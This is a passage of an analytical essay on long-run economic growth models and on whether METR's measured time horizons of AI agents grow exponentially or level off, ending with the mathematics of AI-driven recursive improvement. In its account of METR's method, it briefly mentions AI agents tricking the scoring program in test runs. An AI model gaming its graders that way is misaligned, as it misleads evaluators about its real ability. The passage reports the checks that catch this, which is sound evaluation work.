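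Gordon also asked audiences to choose between indoor toilets and everything invented since 2002, and they laughed at how easy the choice was. But they would choose toilets over the inventions of almost any decade, including most decades when productivity grew quickly.

The larger weakness is that, as with computer chips, the exhaustion of old inventions does not rule out successors. A list of completed improvements drawn up in 1870 would have included canals and sailing ships but not electricity. Gordon knew this, and quoted famous predictions that the telephone and the computer had no future. In 2018, before today's AI systems existed, he still judged the effect of robots and artificial intelligence to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

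His forecast has done well so far. Before the financial crisis he expected US output per person to grow 1.4% a year from 2007 to 2027, and it grew about 1.2% a year up to 2024. This only weakly supports his theory of invention, because he had lowered the forecast to allow for retiring baby-boomers and stagnant education.

### Growth by equal amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, offers a different explanation of the slowdown. He studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. It is the A in

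Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and α is about 0.3. Textbooks assume that A grows by a constant percentage. Philippon found that in the United States, with A set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year. That was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when A had doubled, and it is about 0.8% now. The additions have not shrunk, so on this view there was no slowdown to explain.

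He tested this by fitting a straight line and an exponential to the data for 1947 to 1983 and using each to predict the data through 2019. Both fitted the early data about equally well, but the straight line predicted the later data far better. In 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60% larger than the straight line's.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) repeated the comparison with data to 2022 in *Is Growth Additive?*. They initially gave the exponential a 90% probability, but the American data shifted nearly all of that probability to the straight line. The data up to 1960 were not enough to distinguish the two. China's record is still ambiguous because growth there changed abruptly around 1980.

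Output per hour grows faster than A because firms add capital as productivity rises. It is roughly proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or A^1.43. If A keeps rising by 0.0245 a year, American output per hour will double between now and 2100, although its growth rate will fall from about 1.2% to 0.7%. The growth rate will keep falling towards zero, but output per hour will never reach a ceiling.

Productivity follows a straight line only between breaks, when the slope changes. Philippon found one break in the United States around 1930, when factories and homes were adopting electricity on a large scale, and two in Britain, around 1650 and 1830. The American break raised the yearly addition to productivity from about 0.02 to 0.07, on a scale where productivity was 1 in 1890. A model that allows the slope to change after the fact can fit many different growth histories, and Philippon had to estimate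 productivity before 1890 from income per person.

The breaks nevertheless give the clearest answer to whether growth depends on successive inventions. Philippon suggests that each year has a small probability p, between 0.5% and 1%, of bringing a technology that resets the yearly addition to a fraction ξ of A's current level. Averaged over many possible histories, A then grows exponentially in the long run, at the rate g that solves

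g² + p·g = p·ξ

His three breaks have an average ξ of about 1.5%, which gives a long-run growth rate, g, of 0.6 to 0.8% a year. If p is zero, growth stays linear. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires a continuing supply of inventions like electricity, each adding in proportion to what came before. Three breaks in almost four centuries are too few to show how regularly they occur.

The two models also differ on the lasting value of an invention. Philippon calculates that if the boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, American output today would be about twice as large under exponential growth and about 15% larger under additive growth.

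### Whether ideas run out

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, replied that Gordon had left out science. He argued that technology gives scientists better instruments, such as microscopes and computers, and that their discoveries then make new technologies possible. The easiest inventions may already have been made, but better tools can put harder ones within reach. He also argued that output statistics miss much of the value of new goods. Unlike Gordon's account, Mokyr's explains how new inventions could keep following earlier ones, but it doesn't estimate how quickly they will come.

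Weitzman (1998) had already formalized the optimistic case in *Recombinant Growth*, which treated new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses varieties. The number of possible pairs among n ideas is n(n − 1)/2, which grows much faster than n. Suppose researchers start with 200 ideas, try every pair once, and find that 1% of pairs produce a useful new idea. The stock of ideas then grows by a larger factor each round, from 200 to 399, then to 994, then to more than 5,000.

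Nobody can test that many combinations. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. That fits the chip industry, where firms have always had ideas to try but have needed ever more researchers to double transistor density.

The quality of the combinations matters as well as their number. Twenty steps can be put in about 2 × 10¹⁸ different orders, more than the number of seconds since the universe began. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked how many such combinations are like chicken ice cream, which is possible to make but not worth making.

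Suppose the value of each idea is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are exponentially rare, and only the best idea found so far matters. The best of n ideas is then worth about ln(n) times as much as the average idea. If the number of ideas tested grows exponentially, the value of the best one rises by about the same amount each year, which is Philippon's pattern. Charles Jones (2021) showed in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that growth can be exponential if researchers can draw on every combination of N ingredients. There are 2^N combinations, so the best is worth about N·ln 2, which grows exponentially as long as N does.

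Abundant combinations are therefore compatible with either kind of growth, depending on how many of them people can evaluate. Teng, an economist at Yale, notes that there is still little evidence on how recombination affects growth in practice.

### Accelerating growth over thousands of years

Economic growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer explained this with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. The population's growth rate then rises in proportion to its size, as in von Foerster's doomsday formula. Kremer found that this pattern fit population estimates going back a million years, until modern parents began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

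Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a similar idea to world economic output, which grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He showed how investment can make growth accelerate. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology each start at 1, and output is 1. If people invest enough to double all four, doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, they add 4 units to each, raising them from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36.

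Roodman's equation makes the growth rate proportional to output raised to a power B. Any B above zero gives hyperbolic growth, and he estimated B at about 0.55. He also let random shocks accumulate, so that a plague or a war would affect everything after it. Output in the fitted model still reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

World output is already well below this path. With B at 0.55, output on course to reach infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and would be growing by nearly 9% now. It would total about $130 trillion in 2026, in Roodman's units, but growth of about 3% a year has brought actual output to about $90 trillion. Roodman himself found that growth since 1990 was slower than earlier history implied. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and in one version of his model,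 output collapses after natural resources run out.

Smaller families explain much of why economic growth has fallen short of its earlier acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while growth in world output accelerated over ten thousand years. Both can be true if people once used extra output to raise more children and then stopped. Growth could accelerate again only if some other input to research began to grow with output, which is why there is current interest in AI that does research.

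### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted the same history with separate periods of exponential growth, which he called modes. He used estimates of world output over two million years and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Times faster than the last |
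|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 |

He suggested that a new mode starts as a small sector growing at its own fast rate and takes over when it becomes most of the economy. The date for industry is so late because his equation treats the change from farming as slow and still incomplete. An alternative fit, a simple sum of four exponentials, gives an industrial doubling time of 15 years.

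If the next mode is also 144 to 246 times faster than the last, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson dated the change to between 2067 and 2120, or found that it should already have happened, depending on what he assumed to be similar across modes. The doubling time is less certain than its narrow range makes it look, because the range comes from three ratios, one of which compares an economy with animal brains.

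The industrial row also fits the data poorly. It implies that the economy is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11% a year, but in Roodman's figures the doubling before 2019 took 19 years.

### How weak the ancient data are

Historians have no count of the world's population in 5000 BC, and they often filled such gaps with their own assumptions about how populations grow. Ben Garfinkel makes this point in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he questions whether growth accelerated smoothly before the industrial revolution.

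Whether world population growth appears to speed up after AD 1 depends heavily on the estimate for that year. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's widely used estimates put population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth appears to accelerate. But the true figure for AD 1 could quite possibly be 1.5 times as high, in which case the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth would have slowed.

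Garfinkel considers several alternatives, including a series of three S-curves in which growth slowed during the hunting and farming eras until a breakthrough restarted it. He thinks growth before industry more likely followed no simple pattern and stayed below some rough upper limit.

Roodman replied that simple models are useful because experts often overrate the details of their case, though he agreed that the data are bad and that growth may well have come in episodes. Hanson has also since called the data on the early eras "pretty poor". Growth undoubtedly rose from almost nothing to modern rates, but the data cannot show whether it did so in one smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps, and forecasts of the next acceleration depend on which it was.

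### More economies than atoms

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), asks how long present growth could last. He takes 2% a year, roughly the pace of the richest countries, and continues it for 8,200 years:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the Sun, which is about 2 × 10³⁰ kg. If every atom were hydrogen, the lightest at 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, the galaxy would contain

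(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰) / (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

After 8,200 years of such growth, the economy would have to produce about six times today's entire world output for every atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky rounds the number of atoms up to 10⁷⁰, which gives three times today's output per atom. Nobody could bring in more matter from other galaxies, because even light would travel only 8,200 light years in that time, much less than the width of the Milky Way. Karnofsky adapted the argument from Hanson, whom Vinding (2020) quotes in *The future of growth*. Hanson assumed that the economy keeps doubling every 15 years, which would multiply output by 10²⁰⁰ over ten thousand years.

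Limits on energy would constrain growth much sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use on Earth kept growing at its historical pace, waste heat would boil water at the surface in a little over 400 years.

Some readers objected that value can grow without using more matter, since people can always make better music or medicine. Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, and further arithmetic supports him. A human body has about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so a galaxy made entirely of people would hold about 10⁴² of them. For output to be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's, each person would need an income more than 10³⁸ times the present average, and it is hard to imagine what anyone could buy with that much.

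The argument is strong against endless exponential growth, but it does not rule out endless growth that is slower than exponential. If American productivity kept rising by equal amounts, as Philippon describes, output per hour after 8,200 years would be only about 400 times today's. The argument also gives no reason to expect a slowdown this century, since 8,200 years is about the time since farming villages were new in much of the world.

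Karnofsky accepts that growth could end in stagnation, in collapse, or in an explosion that reaches the limits quickly. The limit set by the number of atoms is compatible with all three. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20. Fast growth is temporary in every case, so the present is unusual even if growth fades from here. Karnofsky thinks an explosion is more likely than stagnation because growth has accelerated over the long run. That inference is weaker than the calculation about atoms because it relies on the ancient data and on a feedback loop that broke when families became smaller.

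### If all growth is one S-curve

A logistic curve cannot describe the whole history of income per person, because its percentage growth rate is highest at the start. Growth in the leading economy instead rose from about 0.2% a year before 1700 to about 2.5% in the middle of the twentieth century. A single S-curve could fit the logarithm of income, because the growth rate would then rise to a peak and fall. Gordon drew such a path, which he called a fantasy, with growth back at 0.2% a year by 2100. In 2005 dollars, his path takes income per person in the leading economy from $1,150 in 1300 to $44,800 in 2007 and $87,000 in 2100.

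Productivity data since 1930 do not show how close the economy is to a ceiling, if one exists. Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly addition to American productivity varies by about as much as its average size, so a twenty-year average is uncertain by more than a fifth. On a logistic curve, the yearly addition is only a quarter smaller at three-quarters of the ceiling than at the inflection point, which is halfway to the ceiling. Twenty years of data could therefore barely distinguish an economy halfway to its ceiling from one three-quarters of the way there, and could not reliably distinguish either from one with no ceiling.

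The transition is transformative wherever the present falls on the curve, because the curve includes the industrial revolution, one of the standards for calling a change transformative. Even on Gordon's path, income rises about 76-fold from the bottom of the curve to the top. Americans' life expectancy has risen from 45 years in 1870 to nearly 80 now. The share of jobs Gordon classifies as unpleasant, such as farm labour and domestic service, fell from 87% to 22% by 2010.

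Whether the rest of the curve would be transformative depends on how much growth remains before it levels off. If Gordon's path is right, income will roughly double between 2007 and 2100, less than the fourfold rise between 1929 and 1988. Another break like the one around 1930, which more than tripled the yearly addition to productivity, would make the curve level off at a much higher point.

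## The length of tasks AI can do, exponential or logistic

Artificial intelligence is a leading candidate for the next break in productivity growth. Much of the argument about whether AI will level off first concerns a single chart from METR, a non-profit research group. The chart shows the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November 2026, METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. In February, Ge and colleagues had fitted a sigmoid to an older version of the data, with the inflection point already past.

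### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers had noticed that AI agents (models that work by themselves with tools such as a code editor) rarely lacked the skill for any single step and failed more often at stringing many steps together. The length of a task therefore seemed a good guide to its difficulty.

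METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR times skilled professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people usually attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

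Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. METR fits this equation to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, and α and β are constants for that agent. The time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β).

This equation is also logistic, but it describes how one agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, not growth over time. METR then plots each agent's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a straight line means exponential growth. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build in an exponential.

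A two-hour time horizon means that an AI agent is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

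### Why percentage scores flatten

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly. This score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to follow an S-curve even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate.

Suppose that an agent's odds of completing a task, p/(1 − p), equal h/t, where h is its time horizon and t is the task's length. If h doubles every four months, so do the odds. The odds are the ratio of the agent's score to the gap between that score and 100%, so the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The table shows how one series of agents scored on two tests.

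| Month | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Score on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 minutes | 6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 15 minutes | 20% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 1 hour | 50% | 2% |
| 24 | 4 hours | 80% | 9% |
| 32 | 16 hours | 94% | 29% |
| 40 | 64 hours | 98% | 62% |

Scores on the one-hour tasks rise fastest in month 16 and have almost stopped rising by month 32, even though the agents keep improving as before. Scores on the 40-hour tasks follow the same curve about 21 months later. A flattening score on one test is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is slowing.

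The time horizon has no such cap, and could even become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on tasks of this kind. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step and gets 99% of steps right, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9% the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. A program that never makes a mistake at long division, however many digits the numbers have, has an infinite time horizon on that task even if it can do nothing else.

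This arithmetic shows how a saturating curve and an exponential can describe the same progress. When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, it seems to have levelled off, but the length of task that the agent can complete rises a hundredfold. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who show that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential growth in task length.

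### The trend from 2019 to 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tests in January 2026. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the estimated doubling times:

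| Period of the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has sped up on either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks changed the recent figures by about a fifth. The estimates for individual models are much less certain:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
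|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

OpenAI made GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic made the Claude models. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

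Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task METR had. To measure a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The time horizon has no ceiling in theory, but a finite set of tasks gives it one in practice, so a plateau above 16 hours would have shown only that METR had run out of hard tasks.

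ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-estimated the trend, allowing for errors in the times people took to complete the tasks, including the attempts in which they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the slope would stay the same if all the horizons shifted equally. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its longer tasks to better engineers, which would change the slope.

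Nguyen and Fithian estimated statistically how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizons were in that easier range from GPT-4 until late 2024, so the growth from one hour to five in 2025 was probably more impressive, relative to the preceding years, than you would conclude from the doubling times. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

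METR replaced the chart on 20 November 2026, using much longer tasks, some of them more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of human work, about 167 hours, around the spring of 2027. Using either end of the interval for Opus 4.6 moves this date up to nine months earlier or four months later, still well before METR's original date of 2030.

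### The logistic fit of February 2026

Ge and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂)))

where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for this curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

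This result is less decisive than it looks, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes and then judged both curves in minutes, a comparison they themselves call unfair.

When a logistic is fitted to time horizons measured in minutes, the 2025 models determine the fit almost entirely. On METR's original tasks, the records between February and November of that year were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. A logistic that has its inflection point in June 2025 and runs close to these figures gives GPT-4 a horizon of under half a minute, whereas METR had measured 5.4 minutes. That estimate is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but it adds no more to the fitting error than missing Codex-Max's 173 minutes by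 five. Ten of the fifteen models therefore have little influence, and the curve's three parameters are fitted mainly to the other five. A straight line would fit those five about as well, and METR's confidence interval for Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

METR's estimates on either side of June 2025, where the fitted curve bends, were 94 and 109 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the bend, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. In December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though its interval included the ceiling. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is about one and a half times the ceiling. METR measured Opus 4.6 on its revised tasks, which tend to give recent models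 higher estimates than the original tasks, but the difference was at most 55% for models tested on both.

Ge and colleagues also offered a more considered model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b is the ability of the basic language model, and r is the contribution of reasoning, the training that makes a model work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fit places the inflection point of basic ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Its average squared error was 204, between the errors of the simple logistic and METR's curve.

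They supported this with a theorem about k technologies whose logistic curves multiply together and whose inflection points are a distance α apart:

f(x) = Π 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − iα))), for i = 1 to k and α ≥ 2

Until the first technology matures, all k are growing and f rises like e^(kx). Each one that saturates lowers the growth rate by about 1. With five technologies, the rate falls in steps from 5 to 0, and after the last inflection point f stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. A series of S-curves can therefore look like a long exponential and still end in a plateau.

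The theorem is correct, but its plateau follows from fixing k in advance. Ge and colleagues say that progress in their model stops unless someone makes a further breakthrough. In the history of computer chips, successor technologies kept arriving. The theorem also fits the recent record badly, because the growth rate of such a product can only fall, while METR's doubling time has shortened. The equation with b and r can speed up for a while because its "1 +" term lets reasoning start from nothing, but the theorem omits that term.

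METR's November results show no sign of a plateau beginning in July 2026, though four months is a short test. The paper's stated purpose was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, which is a weaker claim than its critics attributed to it. Forecasts based on the seven-month doubling trend did turn out wrong, but because they were too low.

### The curves METR and Epoch AI chose to fit

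METR says it did not fit a logistic because it has seen no sign that growth in the time horizon is slowing, and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when a logistic is fitted only to its lower half. Population forecasters had the same problem. These are good reasons not to publish a ceiling, but they don't show that the ceiling is far away. METR also compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola on data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

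A stricter test is to hide the later data when fitting a curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) with eight curves and four measures of ability: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

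On every measure but WeirdML, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Because the lines are fitted to the logarithm of METR's horizon, they mean that the horizon grew exponentially and then grew exponentially at a faster rate. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the present rate precisely. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

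None of the eight curves was a logistic. Six allowed only steady or accelerating growth, and only the pair of lines and the line with one possible break could have shown a slowdown. The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up after 2024, but it provides little evidence about saturation. It is consistent with the central idea of Ge and colleagues, who also credit the recent gains to reasoning but expect those gains to fade as the technique matures. Six-month forecasts made before it matures cannot show whether that expectation is right.

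### The Lindy rule

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander ranked the Pennsylvania forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up were the solar projections and those of the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. Alexander's default, which he takes from Lindy's law, is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

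Alexander illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign showing the time since it last erupted. If the sign shows ten minutes, an eruption within the hour is likely. If it shows 100,000 years, an eruption within the hour is unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long wait.

The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random point in the life of the trend. If the trend has lasted T years, the probability that it lasts at least s more is

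T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old when the essay appeared in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and there is an even chance that it lasts beyond 2033.

Under this rule, the chance that the trend ends within two years depends heavily on when it began. Counting from OpenAI's first GPT model, which Alexander dates to 2017, the chance is 18%. Epoch AI's results suggest that the present pace began with reasoning models in September 2024, and a trend 20 months old has a 55% chance of ending within two years. These percentages refer to different trends, and the faster one could end by falling back to the older one, but people who quote the rule seldom say which trend they mean.

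The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life is also doubtful. People ask how long a trend will last once it has become striking, and it may be most striking shortly before it reaches its limits. In 1965, for example, the aircraft speed record had been rising for 59 years, so the rule gave about a 3% chance that the rise would end within two years, but it had almost ended already. One failure does not refute a probabilistic rule. Alexander himself wondered what the assumed distribution of lifetimes could mean in the case of AI. The distribution has an infinite mean, so "about as long again" describes only the median.

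The rule also concerns how long a trend lasts, while readers of a forecast usually want to know what level it will reach. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow a hundredfold in two years, from 12 hours to about seven months of full-time human work.

### Judgment, and results from real use

A program can score the answer to every task behind METR's trend. These tasks are special because developers can train a model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for success. This method suits coding and mathematics, but not choosing a research direction, because nobody can score that choice quickly.

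The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article also reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, which is hard to reconcile with the judgment that none of the designs was useful. Two ratings are too few to show the shape of a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

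Even on software tasks, automatic checks overstate what models can do. METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge all of an agent's work and not just whether it passes those checks. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

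AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of routine checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), uses such figures to argue against exponential charts in general. It compares horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Estimates derived from the benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were above 110. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of early September and calculated that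 this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes.

A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work would not by itself count against an exponential. That is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmarks about 18 months behind. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If that continues, real work is on a slower curve.

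The evidence for it is thin so far. It covers four months, and the mix of work may have changed in that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, described researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks. It also announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. He also converted the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's index instead of using METR measurements, so an error in the conversion would change every ratio.

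Critics also raised the possibility that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, perhaps because an agent lacked access to a system or because the request made no sense. Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. If the odds of success equal h/t, as in the earlier example, that cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Any impossible tasks would make success in real use level off below 100%, and companies could raise that ceiling only by changing how they assign the work, not by using better models.

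## AI that improves AI, and growth towards a distant ceiling

AI companies increasingly use agents to help build the next generation of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, progress may accelerate. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Such growth would still have a ceiling, and its effects would depend on how high the ceiling is and how quickly AI approaches it.

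### How improvement can feed on itself

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the mathematics of this loop in August 2026, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from an equation that economists use for growth driven by research:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is some measure of how capable AI systems are, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly current capability affects the speed of improvement. As in the equation for solar power above, growth is exponential if r is 1, slower if r is below 1 and hyperbolic if r is above 1. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and r is 1.5. The first tenfold rise takes 2.7 years, the second ten months and the third about three months, and in the formula A becomes infinite four years from the start.

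The value of r depends on how research works. Economists often write

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do the research, L is the computing power they run on multiplied by their efficiency, A. If computing power stays fixed, r comes to 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Chip density would pass this test easily, since Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 0.2 with λ set to 1. Corn yields, with a β of at least 4.5, would fail it. Nobody has a comparably firm figure for AI research.

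None of these formulas has a ceiling. Ord adds one much as Verhulst did, by subtracting a term that is negligible at first and grows with A until it cancels the growth. The result can be the ordinary logistic curve if r is 1, and is a steeper S-curve if r is above 1. For example, multiplying k·A^r by (1 − A/K) gives a curve that bends at r/(r + 1) of its ceiling, which is 60% when r is 1.5. With a ceiling of a million, the accelerating curve in the example above reaches its bend after about four years, while a logistic curve with the same start and the same k takes nearly 28. The accelerating curve levels off decades earlier, at the same ceiling.

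### The shortest possible cycle

A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then. For that, the rounds must shorten quickly enough that their total length is finite.

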